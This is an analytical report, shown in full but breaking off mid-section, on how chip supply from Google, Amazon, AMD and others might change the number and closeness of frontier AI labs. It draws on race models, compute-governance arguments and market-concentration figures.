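# How alternative chip supply would change the number and closeness of frontier AI competitors

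## Chips, frontier labs and the idea of a race

Companies train advanced AI models on specialised chips, most of which Nvidia supplies. Google, Amazon, AMD and a few others design competing chips, and sales of several are growing fast. The question is whether a wider choice of chips would add to the number of leading AI companies or bring the existing ones closer together, and how either change would affect safety.

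It is not obvious whether alternative chips would bring frontier AI companies closer together, because any company with enough money can buy them. A company that is behind because it lacks Nvidia chips could buy from Google or Amazon and catch up, but the leaders can buy from them too, and probably in larger quantities. Meta is spending heavily to catch up in AI, and it signed large cloud deals in late 2025, one of them with Google, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), a newsletter from the research organisation Epoch AI. Anthropic, one of the leaders, accounts for about half of the computing equipment that the chip designer Broadcom, Google's partner on its AI chips, expects to sell through the start of 2028, according to The Daily Upside's *Broadcom Emerges as Anthropic IPO’s Big Winner*.

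### Accelerators and compute

An accelerator is a chip built to do the arithmetic of AI training and use quickly. A language model is a very long list of numbers, which training adjusts in small steps until the model predicts its training text well. Nearly all the work in each step is multiplication and addition on large grids of numbers. Most of these calculations do not depend on one another, so a chip that does thousands at once finishes far sooner than one that does them in order. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) could already do this because drawing video games requires it too. Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium chips do a narrower range of jobs, and their makers market them as cost-effective.

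Training a leading AI model takes a very large number of accelerators. The largest training run known when Epoch AI compiled its key figures, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5×10^26 arithmetic operations. An Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, can do roughly 2×10^15 simple (8-bit) operations a second at its rated peak. At that rate, one H100 would need some 8,000 years to do the same computation. A hundred thousand would need about a month, and longer in practice, since real clusters run well below their rated peak. Epoch estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. It also finds that the size of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s and cost around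 $35 billion.

Compute is the computing capacity a developer can use to train models, run experiments or run finished models for customers (inference). To add up chips of different makes, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts them into H100-equivalents. It divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplies by the number of chips. A million of Google's seventh-generation TPUs come to about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch calls this an imperfect proxy because it uses theoretical specifications, and memory, networking or software can keep a chip's actual performance well below them.

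Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, describe the belief behind this demand, which is that AI takes on harder tasks the more data and computing power it gets. They report that technology executives conclude from this that whoever has the most compute will build the best systems and make the most profit. That conclusion goes well beyond the belief, because more compute may improve any given company's model without making the best-supplied company's model the best.

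### Who designs the chips

Five chip designers account for the large majority of the world's AI computing power. The table gives Epoch's estimates of what each shipped between April and June 2026, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google*.

| Designer | Accelerators | Usual route to a developer | Share of computing power shipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | GPUs | bought, or rented from a cloud company | 62.5% |
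| Google | TPUs | rented from Google's cloud, and since 2026 also sold | 25.4% |
| Amazon | Trainium | rented from Amazon's cloud | 4.6% |
| AMD | GPUs | bought, or rented from a cloud company | 4.1% |
| Huawei | Ascend | bought, mostly in China | 3.2% |

The top of most of Epoch's ranges is about twice the bottom, and Epoch trusts its Amazon figures least. Nvidia's lead is large on each of the available measures, but its size depends on the measure and on what the chips are used for. Hindustan Times also cites a New York Times estimate that Nvidia makes about 90% of the chips in big AI projects. A second Epoch index models how many simultaneous requests from AI agents a chip could serve. The Russian-language article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports that Nvidia's Blackwell generation alone held about 73% of the capacity installed by mid-2026 on that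 index, compared with 50% of peak computing power. The index covers running models, not training them, and when Epoch checked it against a real model, Nvidia's best Blackwell system reached about half the modelled speed.

Google has probably gained since the spring. Somala and You (2026), in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, estimate that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with twice the total computing power of the previous quarter's shipments. Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose 21% over roughly the same months, to $107.6 billion, according to figures in Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026). Revenue is a rough measure of computing power, especially while Nvidia is changing chip generations, but the difference in growth is big enough to suggest a shift.

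Alternative supply means accelerators from designers other than Nvidia that AI developers can buy or rent. It is smaller than the 37.5% or so that Nvidia did not ship, because Google keeps many of its TPUs for its own services and Huawei sells mainly in China, where US export controls largely block Nvidia's best products. An American lab short of chips can therefore turn to Amazon, AMD and the TPUs that Google is willing to sell or rent.

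Rival chip designers also depend on each other. Google and Microsoft design their own accelerators but run racks of Rubin, Nvidia's newest chips, in their clouds. TSMC, a contract manufacturer in Taiwan, makes most of Nvidia's processors and supplies Nvidia's competitors too. Developers cannot easily switch between makes of chip. AMD says its programming tools and Nvidia's are "not directly interchangeable". Amazon says widely used AI software runs on Trainium unchanged, but Anna Wu, an analyst quoted by Hindustan Times, says moving work away from Nvidia is slow and costly.

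### The labs and their ties to chip designers

A frontier lab is a company whose best model is at or near the highest capability available at the time. A trailing lab is behind the leader and trying to reach the frontier. The number of frontier labs depends on how close to the highest capability a lab must be to count. Epoch's newsletter lists the five developers with probably the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) but adds that they are not necessarily the leaders in model quality. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) likewise counts five companies able to spend the billions that a cutting-edge model costs, and judges that three of them are getting little for their money. The other two, OpenAI and Anthropic, also held the top places on Epoch's index of general capability in September. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives OpenAI's GPT-6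 Astra 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 164. A strict definition could therefore give two frontier labs and a generous one five, and much of the argument about whether chips "add a lab" will depend on which definition is used.

Most of the five have some tie to a chip designer, and the ties differ in kind.

Google DeepMind is a division of Google, so the company that designs the TPU also competes at the frontier with it.

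Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is independent, but its suppliers own a good part of it. Under the terms it disclosed on 17 November 2026 for its initial public offering, Amazon was to hold 14.7% and Google 13.7%. Seven chip and cloud suppliers, including Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, also agreed to buy a combined $26 billion of its stock, with Google and Nvidia taking $10 billion each, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). The Amazon and Google stakes carry no votes, and Anthropic's founders keep control, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. Broadcom has also guaranteed $30 billion of a $35 billion deal under which Anthropic leases TPUs.

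OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has begun designing a chip of its own with Broadcom. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reported that Broadcom had also joined the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to make possible more than 20 gigawatts of computing infrastructure for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028. (The industry often measures data centres by the electricity they draw. OpenAI's whole capacity at the end of 2025 was 1.9 gigawatts.)

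Meta also works with Broadcom on chips, though Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) that Nvidia has supplied most of Meta's AI compute so far. xAI, now part of SpaceX, relies mainly on its own data centres in Memphis and has agreed to rent all of one to Anthropic.

These ties make it harder to treat alternative chip suppliers as neutral sellers open to any newcomer. Google sells chips to Anthropic, owns a stake in it and competes with it. It has reasons to want Anthropic well supplied, but it is less clear why it would help a third lab catch up with both of them.

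### Race models

The claim that more or closer competitors are dangerous rests largely on race models from game theory. In the simplest version, several teams are trying to be first to build some very powerful AI, and each decides how much effort to put into safety, which slows it down. The team that is fastest after this slowdown wins, and the chance of a disaster depends on how careful the winner was. A leader who is six months ahead can spend three extra months on testing and still come first. If the lead is only one month, the same three months let the follower win unless the follower is just as careful, which the leader cannot count on. Each team therefore has a reason to skimp on safety, even if every team would prefer a world in which all of them test properly.

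The simple race model assumes that there is a finish line, that coming first matters a lot, and that safety work slows competitors down. Each assumption is open to dispute. The bigger gap for this report is that the model leaves out chips. In the model, chips could matter only through their effect on capability, so drawing conclusions about chip supply requires explaining how it affects each competitor's capability.

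### The argument in four premises

Written out, the case that alternative supply makes AI development less safe runs like this.

1. **Wider supply gives trailing labs more compute.** This fails if the leaders take most of the new chips, or if the new designs compete with Nvidia's for the same factory space and add little to the total. Epoch found that OpenAI roughly quadrupled its computing power in each of 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025, which is some reason for worry on the first count.
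2. **More compute adds labs to the frontier or narrows the gap**, the gap being the distance in capability between the leader and the next lab. Meta is the awkward case. It owned more AI compute at the end of 2025 than OpenAI rented (about 2.3 million H100-equivalents against 1.7 million), yet Second Thoughts judged in 2026 that it had never produced a cutting-edge general-purpose model. Perhaps half of Meta's chips were choosing advertisements and posts at the time, so the case is suggestive and no more.
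3. **More rivals, or closer ones, cut safety.** Here the race models do their work. Safety means things a lab can actually trade for speed, such as months of testing before a release, or staff and compute that could have gone into the next model.
4. **A weaker leader cannot slow the field.** If the second-placed lab is a year behind, a leader that pauses for six months delays the arrival of the next level of capability by six months. If the second-placed lab is a month behind and keeps going, the pause mostly changes who gets there first.

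Each premise will be tested separately because they can fail separately. Getting from "Nvidia has competitors" to "labs take less care" requires the first three to all be true. If each of those has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all three are true is about 51%.

The fourth premise does not depend on the third. It requires only that the leader's lead has shrunk, and it could hold even if no lab ever cut a safety test. Anthropic, one of the leaders, has already written something like this premise into a legal document, its share prospectus. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) takes it to mean that Anthropic will not slow frontier development on its own, only as part of an industry-wide effort.

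The best argument on the other side reverses the fourth premise. A leader can slow the whole field by slowing down itself, or force its rivals to hurry by going fast. A supply of chips that no single company can corner might take away both powers. Whether that is a loss depends on which power a dominant lab would have used, and on whether several strong labs would hurry one another as much as one dominant lab would.

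## What a second source of chips changes: quantity, price and who gets them

The first premise, that wider supply gives trailing labs more compute, treats three effects as one. A second source of chips could increase the number of accelerators in the world, lower the price of a unit of compute, and change who gets the accelerators. Any of these can happen without the others, and each has different consequences for a trailing lab.

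Suppose the leading lab has two million H100-equivalents and the follower has one million. If the world's supply doubles and every buyer takes its usual share, the leader has four million and the follower has two million. The follower can now attempt a larger training run than before, but it still has half as many chips as the leader. Halving the price would have the same effect if both labs kept their budgets and the extra chips were available. If a cloud company instead moves 500,000 of the leader's original two million chips to the follower, each lab has 1.5 million, with no change in total supply or price.

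Compute has already changed hands on that scale, but in the opposite direction, from a trailing lab to a leader. According to Epoch AI, xAI is renting Anthropic its Colossus 1 data centre, which holds about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of that data centre's successor, for up to $15 billion a year. The deal added nothing to the world's stock of chips.

The supply of compute can also grow without the price falling. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, yet Epoch reports that the hourly price of a GPU rose about 30% in the first months of 2026. In November Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, said that customers renewing multiyear rentals of Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, had agreed to pay up to twice their original rate. Observer reported that rents for the newer B300 had risen more than 60% since its introduction.

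A lower price without more chips does less than it seems to. TPUs cost about 30% less than Nvidia's GPUs and process data at a competitive rate, according to a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst whom the newspaper quotes in The Straits Times' *Google escalates Nvidia rivalry with specialised versions of AI chips* (2026). But Google has already contracted every TPU it has available. When a seller has nothing left, a lower list price does not get the next lab a single chip. It mainly benefits whoever holds a contract, and a cloud company that buys cheaply can still rent the chips out at the going rate and keep the difference. (Whether cheaper compute would make labs more careful or less is a question for the race models.)

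Total chip supply may barely rise, because rival designs compete for the same memory and the same factories, especially TSMC's. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, finds that one firm does close to 90% of advanced packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory, and that three firms make essentially all high-bandwidth memory, the fast kind that accelerators need. Google is short of both memory and manufacturing capacity. Nvidia's commitments to buy supplies and capacity rose from $119 billion to $390 billion in two quarters, and it attributed the latest jump mainly to multiyear memory contracts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). So the memory in a TPU is often memory that a GPU would otherwise have used. Nvidia's deals also pay for new capacity, not just reserve it, through 2028 and at nearly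 every stage of production, as Uko (2026) describes in *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity*. Orders from Google and AMD presumably push suppliers to expand too, but it is unclear how much capacity those orders add beyond what Nvidia's alone would have.

### Who owns the chips and who uses them

If a second source hardly changes the total supply of chips, it can help a trailing lab mainly by changing who gets them. The record so far is not encouraging. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Ownership became more concentrated even as Google's and Amazon's own chips grew into a large business. Google held the most, with about five million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total, and Epoch AI attributes its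 lead to its TPUs.

Part of that follows from Epoch AI's methodology, which credits TPUs to Google and Trainium chips to Amazon, whoever rents them. The five companies accounted for only a little over half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025. A shift from Nvidia's chips to Google's or Amazon's therefore raises the five companies' share in Epoch's count, even if a small lab rents the chips. Epoch says it will revisit the rule, because Broadcom plans to sell TPUs directly to outside customers such as Anthropic.

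Companies' shares of AI compute use differ considerably from their shares of ownership, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute. Epoch estimates that OpenAI was using 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. The range is wide mostly because the world total is uncertain. Companies had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by then, but chips take time to install. OpenAI's 1.7 million were 11% of the roughly 16 million running if installation takes one quarter, or 14% of roughly 12 million if it takes two.

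Anthropic probably had more than a million H100-equivalents and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. Together with OpenAI, they had 20% to 30% of the world total. Epoch guesses that the AI labs inside Google and Meta each used roughly half of their parent company's chips, which adds about 15%. The five labs together therefore probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. Epoch warns that these estimates are more tentative than its usual work.

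The other half or more of the compute went to ranking advertisements and posts, running models that anyone can download, and serving smaller developers, among other things. That matters for the first premise, because a lab with enough money could already have bid for a great deal of compute without a second source of chips. A shortage of Nvidia chips explains why compute was expensive better than it explains why there were so few frontier labs.

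But leaders can bid for the other half too, and they have been doing so faster than anyone else. Epoch gives a simple illustration in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute between them and quadruple their compute every year while the world's stock triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. Epoch doubts that such growth can last, but if something like it happened, there would be little compute left for trailing labs by the early 2030s, regardless of who designed the chips.

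### Who has signed for the next chips

Michael Cembalest, a strategist at J.P. Morgan, added up the computing capacity that large AI labs have announced for deployment in 2026 or later, and Exame (2026) published his totals.

| Supplier | Announced capacity (gigawatts) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GPUs | 12.11 | 28% |
| Custom chips with Broadcom | 10 | 23% |
| AMD GPUs | 8 | 18% |
| Amazon Trainium | 7 | 16% |
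| Google TPUs | 6 | 14% |
| Cerebras, a smaller American designer | 0.75 | 2% |

The 28% in the first row is a share of promises, and some of the data centres behind them do not exist yet. It therefore can't be compared directly with the 83% of AI chip revenue between 2023 and 2025 that Cembalest also credits to Nvidia, and the gap between the two does not show a collapse in Nvidia's position. Two systems that draw the same power can also do very different amounts of work. A count of lab deals also leaves out chips that cloud companies buy for their general stock and rent out later. Amazon plans to install another two million Nvidia GPUs over the next two years, as Goldstuck reports in *AWS re:Invent*, and many of them will presumably run some lab's models. The count probably understates TPUs as well, because Google DeepMind can use Google's chips without announcing a deal.

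The table shows that labs want suppliers other than Nvidia badly enough to sign for about 32 gigawatts of alternatives, about 17 times OpenAI's entire capacity at the end of 2025.

Most of the identifiable buyers are leaders. OpenAI agreed in October 2025 to take 6 gigawatts of AMD's GPUs, and Anthropic agreed in July 2026 to take up to 2 gigawatts. Together, these deals make up the whole AMD row. Anthropic's April deal with Amazon, for up to 5 gigawatts, makes up most of the Trainium row. OpenAI also has a chip project with Broadcom and plans to buy TPUs, according to Bloomberg. The Nvidia row may be largely OpenAI's too, because Nvidia announced a partnership in 2025 to deploy at least 10 gigawatts of its systems for OpenAI.

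The AMD row leaves no room for a third buyer, however, so Cembalest may not have counted trailing labs' deals. His figures are good evidence that the leaders are buying alternative chips heavily, but they do little to rule out similar purchases by other labs.

Meta is the clearest case of a trailing lab that has bought alternative chips. It is a TPU customer and rents from Google's cloud, and Epoch estimates that Meta and Microsoft bought most of the AI GPUs AMD sold in 2024. The Straits Times also lists as TPU customers Apple, which is not usually counted in the race, and Jump Trading, a trading firm with thousands of TPUs. Oracle may matter more for newcomers than either, because from 2027 it will rent TPUs to its own cloud customers. A developer that Google turned away could then try Oracle. Smaller cloud companies are also taking an interest in chips from Nvidia's rivals. The Information's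 *AMD and Google Chip Away at Nvidia as Huang Exit Shakes Customers* gives the example of Cirrascale, which runs 25 data centres.

Anthropic is hard to classify because it has been both a follower and a leader. An internal OpenAI memo put Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2025 at 1.4 gigawatts, about 70% of OpenAI's, and its cloud bill for the year was reportedly just over 40% of OpenAI's. By April 2026 it was running more than a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. It therefore committed to alternative chips on a large scale while it was the smaller lab, and anyone running this test in 2025 would have counted it as a follower that gained from a second source, though that doesn't settle whether the chips took it to the frontier. It never relied only on alternative chips, since it also rented Nvidia GPUs from Amazon and Google.

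The size of the commitments now makes it harder for another trailing lab to do the same. Anthropic must spend at least $114.5 billion with Google through 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon through 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026). It expects to pay another $125 billion to $150 billion for TPU capacity that suppliers will deliver between 2028 and 2031. Anthropic will therefore have reserved TPUs three years before a lab that starts looking for them in 2029.

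The second is the work of moving software from one make of chip to another. Jump Trading spent several years trying out TPUs before it signed a large contract. By contrast, Cembalest reports that an unnamed frontier lab said it could now adapt its models to AMD's GPUs in three days with help from its own AI model, a job that would once have taken six to twelve months. This is a single anonymous anecdote and may not generalise. If it does, switching is getting easier fastest for the labs with the best models, although a trailing lab could probably pay to use one of those models for the same job.

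### The power to ration

A seller that cannot meet demand at the price it charges has to choose whom to serve, and Nvidia has been in that position for some time. In Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), managers said that customers' forecasts pointed to sales doubling in the following year, but that the company expected growth of about 70% because supply was short. Taiwanese manufacturers cited in Leon's *PC Gamers Face Another Price Squeeze as NVIDIA Slashes Gaming GPU Supply* (2026) say new orders for the B300 take 26 to 40 weeks to ship.

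Even a modest shortage gives the seller a lot of power. Suppose Nvidia sold 100 units last year, customers want 200 this year, and it can make 170. It could give everyone 85% of what they asked for, or it could fill every other order in full and let one customer absorb the whole shortfall. If that customer bought 25 units last year and wants 50 now, it gets 20, so its supply of new chips shrinks while its rivals' supply doubles.

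Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and other Chinese developers ordered about six million of one Nvidia chip and expect to receive tens of thousands over four months, according to the Bloomberg report in The Standard's *Nvidia China clients to get 1pc of ordered RTX chips* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has always closely watched how the company divides its chips among cloud customers, according to The Information's *Unpacking the Mystery of Getting Chip Allocation From Nvidia*.

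Nvidia could shorten the queue by charging more, and the rise in rents suggests that many customers would pay. The chips would then go to whoever had the most money, mostly the leaders and the big cloud companies. If Nvidia instead keeps prices lower and rations chips, it chooses who gets them, and it has reasons to spread them around. Its largest customers are designing chips to replace its own, so it gains from having many other buyers. Fortune (2025) reported that Huang has defended Nvidia's investments in AI companies by saying it is important that its chips run all the top models. In the quarter that ended in October 2026, Nvidia's data-centre sales to the giant cloud companies were 71% higher than a year earlier, and its data-centre sales to other customers were 195% higher.

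If Google and Amazon take some of Nvidia's chip sales, trailing labs might become more dependent on their competitors, which would weaken the case that a second source helps them. Nvidia develops some models, but it has no frontier lab to protect. Google and Amazon both do their own frontier work, and Google's is among the best.

Nvidia finances some of its customers as well as selling them chips. It held $101 billion of equity in AI start-ups and smaller cloud companies that buy from it, according to the investor Tunguz (2026). It also guarantees to pay for a minimum portion of a data centre for some of those cloud companies (Fortune, 2026), which should make it easier for them to borrow. This support could keep a weaker lab or its supplier in business. But the largest guarantee, up to $105 billion out of a possible $118 billion, backs a campus in Ohio where OpenAI plans to lease space.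 Nvidia's financing has more clearly increased the number of cloud companies than the number of labs.

Google and Amazon have a plainer conflict of interest. Google DeepMind cannot use the TPUs that Google sells to Anthropic. In its prospectus, Anthropic calls its cloud suppliers "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors" and warns that they could favour their own models. They can also see its prices and commercial terms. dpa-AFX's *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026) relayed reports, based on a leaked version of the filing, that Anthropic was struggling to get capacity because Amazon, Google and Microsoft increasingly saw it as a competitor.

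There is reason to doubt that explanation. Anthropic owes the same companies at least $269 billion under signed contracts, and it says it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment" (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, 2026). Ordinary scarcity would produce the same struggle. Google also has a lot to lose by turning customers away. Bloomberg Intelligence expects its sales of TPUs and related products outside its cloud to grow from $12 billion in 2026 to more than $135 billion by 2028. A newcomer in which Google owns no stake has less reason to count on Google supplying it.

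Having two suppliers protects a lab against either one of them. A lab whose models run on TPUs, Trainium and GPUs can move some of its work if one supplier refuses to sell or raises prices, and each supplier knows this. This protection is weaker when all suppliers are sold out, because the second supplier can then provide chips only by diverting them from another customer. It is strongest for labs that already use several makes of chip, such as Anthropic, which uses four.

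### Governments and the chip sellers

A government can require a seller to do what the seller could choose to do for commercial reasons. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms. Large data centres are hard to hide, chips can be counted, and a few companies control several steps in making them. A government can also keep chips out of someone's hands, which is much harder to do with an algorithm once it has spread. They discuss measures such as compulsory reports from cloud companies on large training runs, requiring several parties to agree before a risky run starts, and using control over compute to change the overall pace of AI progress.

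American export controls on China already work by restricting what a few chip designers may sell, so the government does not have to find and police every Chinese developer. A seller with more orders than it can fill may also be able to set its own conditions. In November, The Standard carried a Financial Times report that Nvidia had ordered data-centre customers to reduce their exposure to China.

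More chip designers would weaken this lever only to the extent that the supply-chain steps they depend on are also less concentrated. Akimitsu measures concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which squares each firm's percentage market share and sums the squares. A monopoly scores 10,000 and five equal-sized firms score 2,000. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same concentration. All the scores below are Akimitsu's except the one for accelerator design, which is calculated with the same formula from Epoch's shipment shares for April to June 2026.

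| Step | Index | Equal firms |
|---|---|---|
| Printing the most advanced circuits (the machines) | 10,000 | 1.0 |
| Advanced packaging | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Accelerator design | about 4,600 | 2.2 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Cloud computing | 1,410 | 7.1 |

If the alternatives did very well and the five designers ended up with 40%, 30%, 15%, 10% and 5% of shipments, the concentration score for accelerator design would fall to 2,850, equivalent to 3.5 equal firms. The score for packaging would not change. A government that could set conditions on packaging would affect GPUs, TPUs and Trainium chips together, however many designers there were.

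Akimitsu points out that the most concentrated steps in chip production are in foreign or state hands, beyond the reach of American antitrust law, and that the United States has to contest them through export controls and industrial policy. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD are all American companies that Washington can regulate directly, so having four large designers instead of one adds only a little administrative work. A designer outside its reach would be a much bigger problem. Huawei is the obvious candidate, though its share is still small. Sastry and colleagues list this among the risks of their own proposal, since controls on chips give the targeted countries a reason to build a separate supply.

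Alternative supply may weaken governments' control over who gets chips more by changing who the sellers are than by adding more of them. When Nvidia sells chips to a lab, a government can forbid the sale, delay it or attach conditions. When Google DeepMind trains a model on Google's own TPUs, there is no sale, so export licences and rules about customers do not cover that compute. A regulator would instead need rules about what a company may do with chips it already has. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic are both working on their own chips.

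## Whether easier access to chips adds frontier labs

New access to TPUs or Trainium chips would bring a trailing lab to the frontier only if compute was what it lacked, and several labs have clearly lacked something else. The number of labs already at the frontier depends on the counting rule, and defensible rules gave counts from two to about twenty in 2026.

### Ways of counting

The simplest way to count frontier labs is to include every lab whose best model scores within a set distance of the top model. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines nine evaluations of office work, coding, science and general knowledge into an Intelligence Index. Its *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the top score, 65, in November 2026. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second with 62 and Google's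 Gemini 4 Carbon at 60. That makes two frontier labs if the allowed distance is three points and three if it is five.

The table applies the five-point rule to four rankings from the second half of 2026. The July figures come from Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026).

| Ranking | Best score | Other labs within five points |
|---|---|---|
| 17 July | Anthropic, 60 | OpenAI 59, Moonshot AI 57 |
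| 1 September | Anthropic, 66 | OpenAI 61, xAI 61 |
| Later in September | Anthropic and OpenAI, 53 | Meta 48 |
| 17 November | Anthropic, 65 | OpenAI 62, Google 60 |

The count is three every time, but the third lab keeps changing. Some of that variation comes from changes to the tests. On 1 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 66. Later that month it replaced one test and added another, and the same model scored 53. xAI's Grok 4.6 fell from a tie for fourth place to outside the top six. Only differences within a row therefore mean much, and Raschka (2026), who records the scores in a gallery of model designs, also warns against comparing versions of the index. Model settings also affect comparisons within a row. Mowshowitz notes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the top models tie at 62 when Fable 5.2 runs one notch below its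 maximum effort.

A stricter rule counts only labs that have held the top score. On the Intelligence Index, Anthropic, OpenAI (in a tie) and Google all did so between September and November. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* describes the latest change, from Google to Anthropic. Epoch AI's index of general capability goes back further. Its record has passed from one lab to another 12 times since GPT-4 in March 2023, according to the data site Globaia, though two labs trading places could produce the same count. Epoch AI finds that every record-holder since 2023 has been American. In November, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were also the top two models on Epoch AI's index (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Fable 5.2 was first on both indexes, but GPT-6.2 Astra came first on a set of 206 professional tasks built with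 14 outside partners (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*).

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index gives a third kind of count if it is applied to the market shares of labs instead of chip suppliers. Suppose four labs hold 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of a market. The squares of their shares add up to 3,000, so the market is as concentrated as one with 3.3 equal firms. If a fifth lab enters and takes 5% of each incumbent's business, the shares become 38%, 28.5%, 19%, 9.5% and 5%, the index falls to about 2,730, and the equivalent number of firms rises to 3.7. The new lab adds one to the head count but only about a third of a firm to the equivalent number.

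Akimitsu calculates that this index for AI models, measured by usage, was 1,149 in July 2026, equivalent to nearly nine equal-sized firms. Measured by the number of frontier models each organisation released in 2025, it was about 490, equivalent to about twenty. Both are well below 1,800, the level above which American agencies call a market highly concentrated. Grouping the same developers by country gives a provisional 5,539 for 2026, equivalent to fewer than two equal-sized countries.

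The usage figure comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many companies' models, and Akimitsu warns that it is not a complete count. Chinese models accounted for about 66% of OpenRouter's activity that month, although no Chinese lab has ever held Epoch's record. The 2025 count uses a very broad definition of "frontier" that includes 164 models.

Distance from the best model is the most useful measure for the safety argument. A leader has reason to hurry when another lab could overtake it, and a lab 20 points behind cannot do that soon, even if it has a lot of cheap traffic. A cut-off of five points is arbitrary, but it makes it possible to ask concretely whether wider chip supply could bring a lab within five points of the best model when it would otherwise have stayed further back.

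### The case for entry, and labs with many chips

The argument that it could has three premises.

1. Compute is the cost that keeps other companies away from the frontier.
2. Alternative supply lowers that cost for them.
3. When the cost is low enough, some of them build a frontier model.

The second premise is already doubtful, because the leaders have signed for so much of the new capacity. Assuming it holds anyway, we can test the first premise against the record. If that premise is right, the labs at the frontier should be the ones with a great deal of compute.

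Google fits that prediction least well. It owned more AI compute than anyone else at the end of 2025, yet in mid-July 2026 six other labs had a model above 50 on the Intelligence Index and Google did not. By November a Google model had led the index. Google had the best access to chips of any company throughout, so something other than access probably explains most of the change. However, about half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and Epoch AI is unsure whether Google DeepMind, its AI lab, had more compute than OpenAI.

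Meta's lab probably had less compute than OpenAI at the end of 2025, despite the size of the company's fleet. Meta's subsequent recruiting is better evidence of what it lacked than the size of its fleet. Epoch reports that Mark Zuckerberg delivered soup to top researchers, offered them enormous pay and promised "industry-leading levels of compute". A company short only of chips would not have needed to do this. By September 2026 Meta was five points behind the leaders. It had also signed cloud deals with Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, so new staff and new compute arrived together, and it is unclear which mattered more to its recovery. The promise of compute was part of the offer to researchers, which suggests that the two are hard to separate, since a lab without chips will struggle to hire people who want to run large experiments.

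xAI is a weaker example of a rich lab that trailed. At the end of 2025 it had less than half of OpenAI's compute and probably less than Anthropic had. On 1 September its best model had the same score as OpenAI's best in that ranking, so xAI may have got more out of its chips than its reputation suggests. But it had also agreed to rent the whole of one data centre to Anthropic. If xAI's managers had thought that those chips would take them into the lead, they would probably have kept them. The rent may simply have been too good to refuse, since Epoch thinks Anthropic could be paying a large premium, and xAI is planning to expand its other main site to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents.

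### Labs with fewer chips

Epoch's list of the five developers with the most compute does not include Mistral or any Chinese lab, so these labs probably all had less compute than xAI. They vary widely in how close they have come to the frontier.

Moonshot AI, a Chinese start-up, came closest. Its Kimi K3 was third on the Intelligence Index in July, three points behind the leader. A source told CNBC, in a report quoted by Willison, that an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, cost $4.6 million to train. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour per chip, that would pay for about 3,200 H100s for a month, roughly 1/200 of xAI's fleet. CNBC could not verify the figure. Such figures also usually cover only the final training run, leaving out salaries, failed experiments and the cost of running the model for customers, so a lab needs far more compute than they suggest. Even if the true cost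 was ten times higher, it would be small beside what OpenAI or Anthropic spends.

DeepSeek, which became famous for training models cheaply, is no longer very close to the leaders on this measure. Its V4 Pro scored 36 points in September, when the leaders scored 53.

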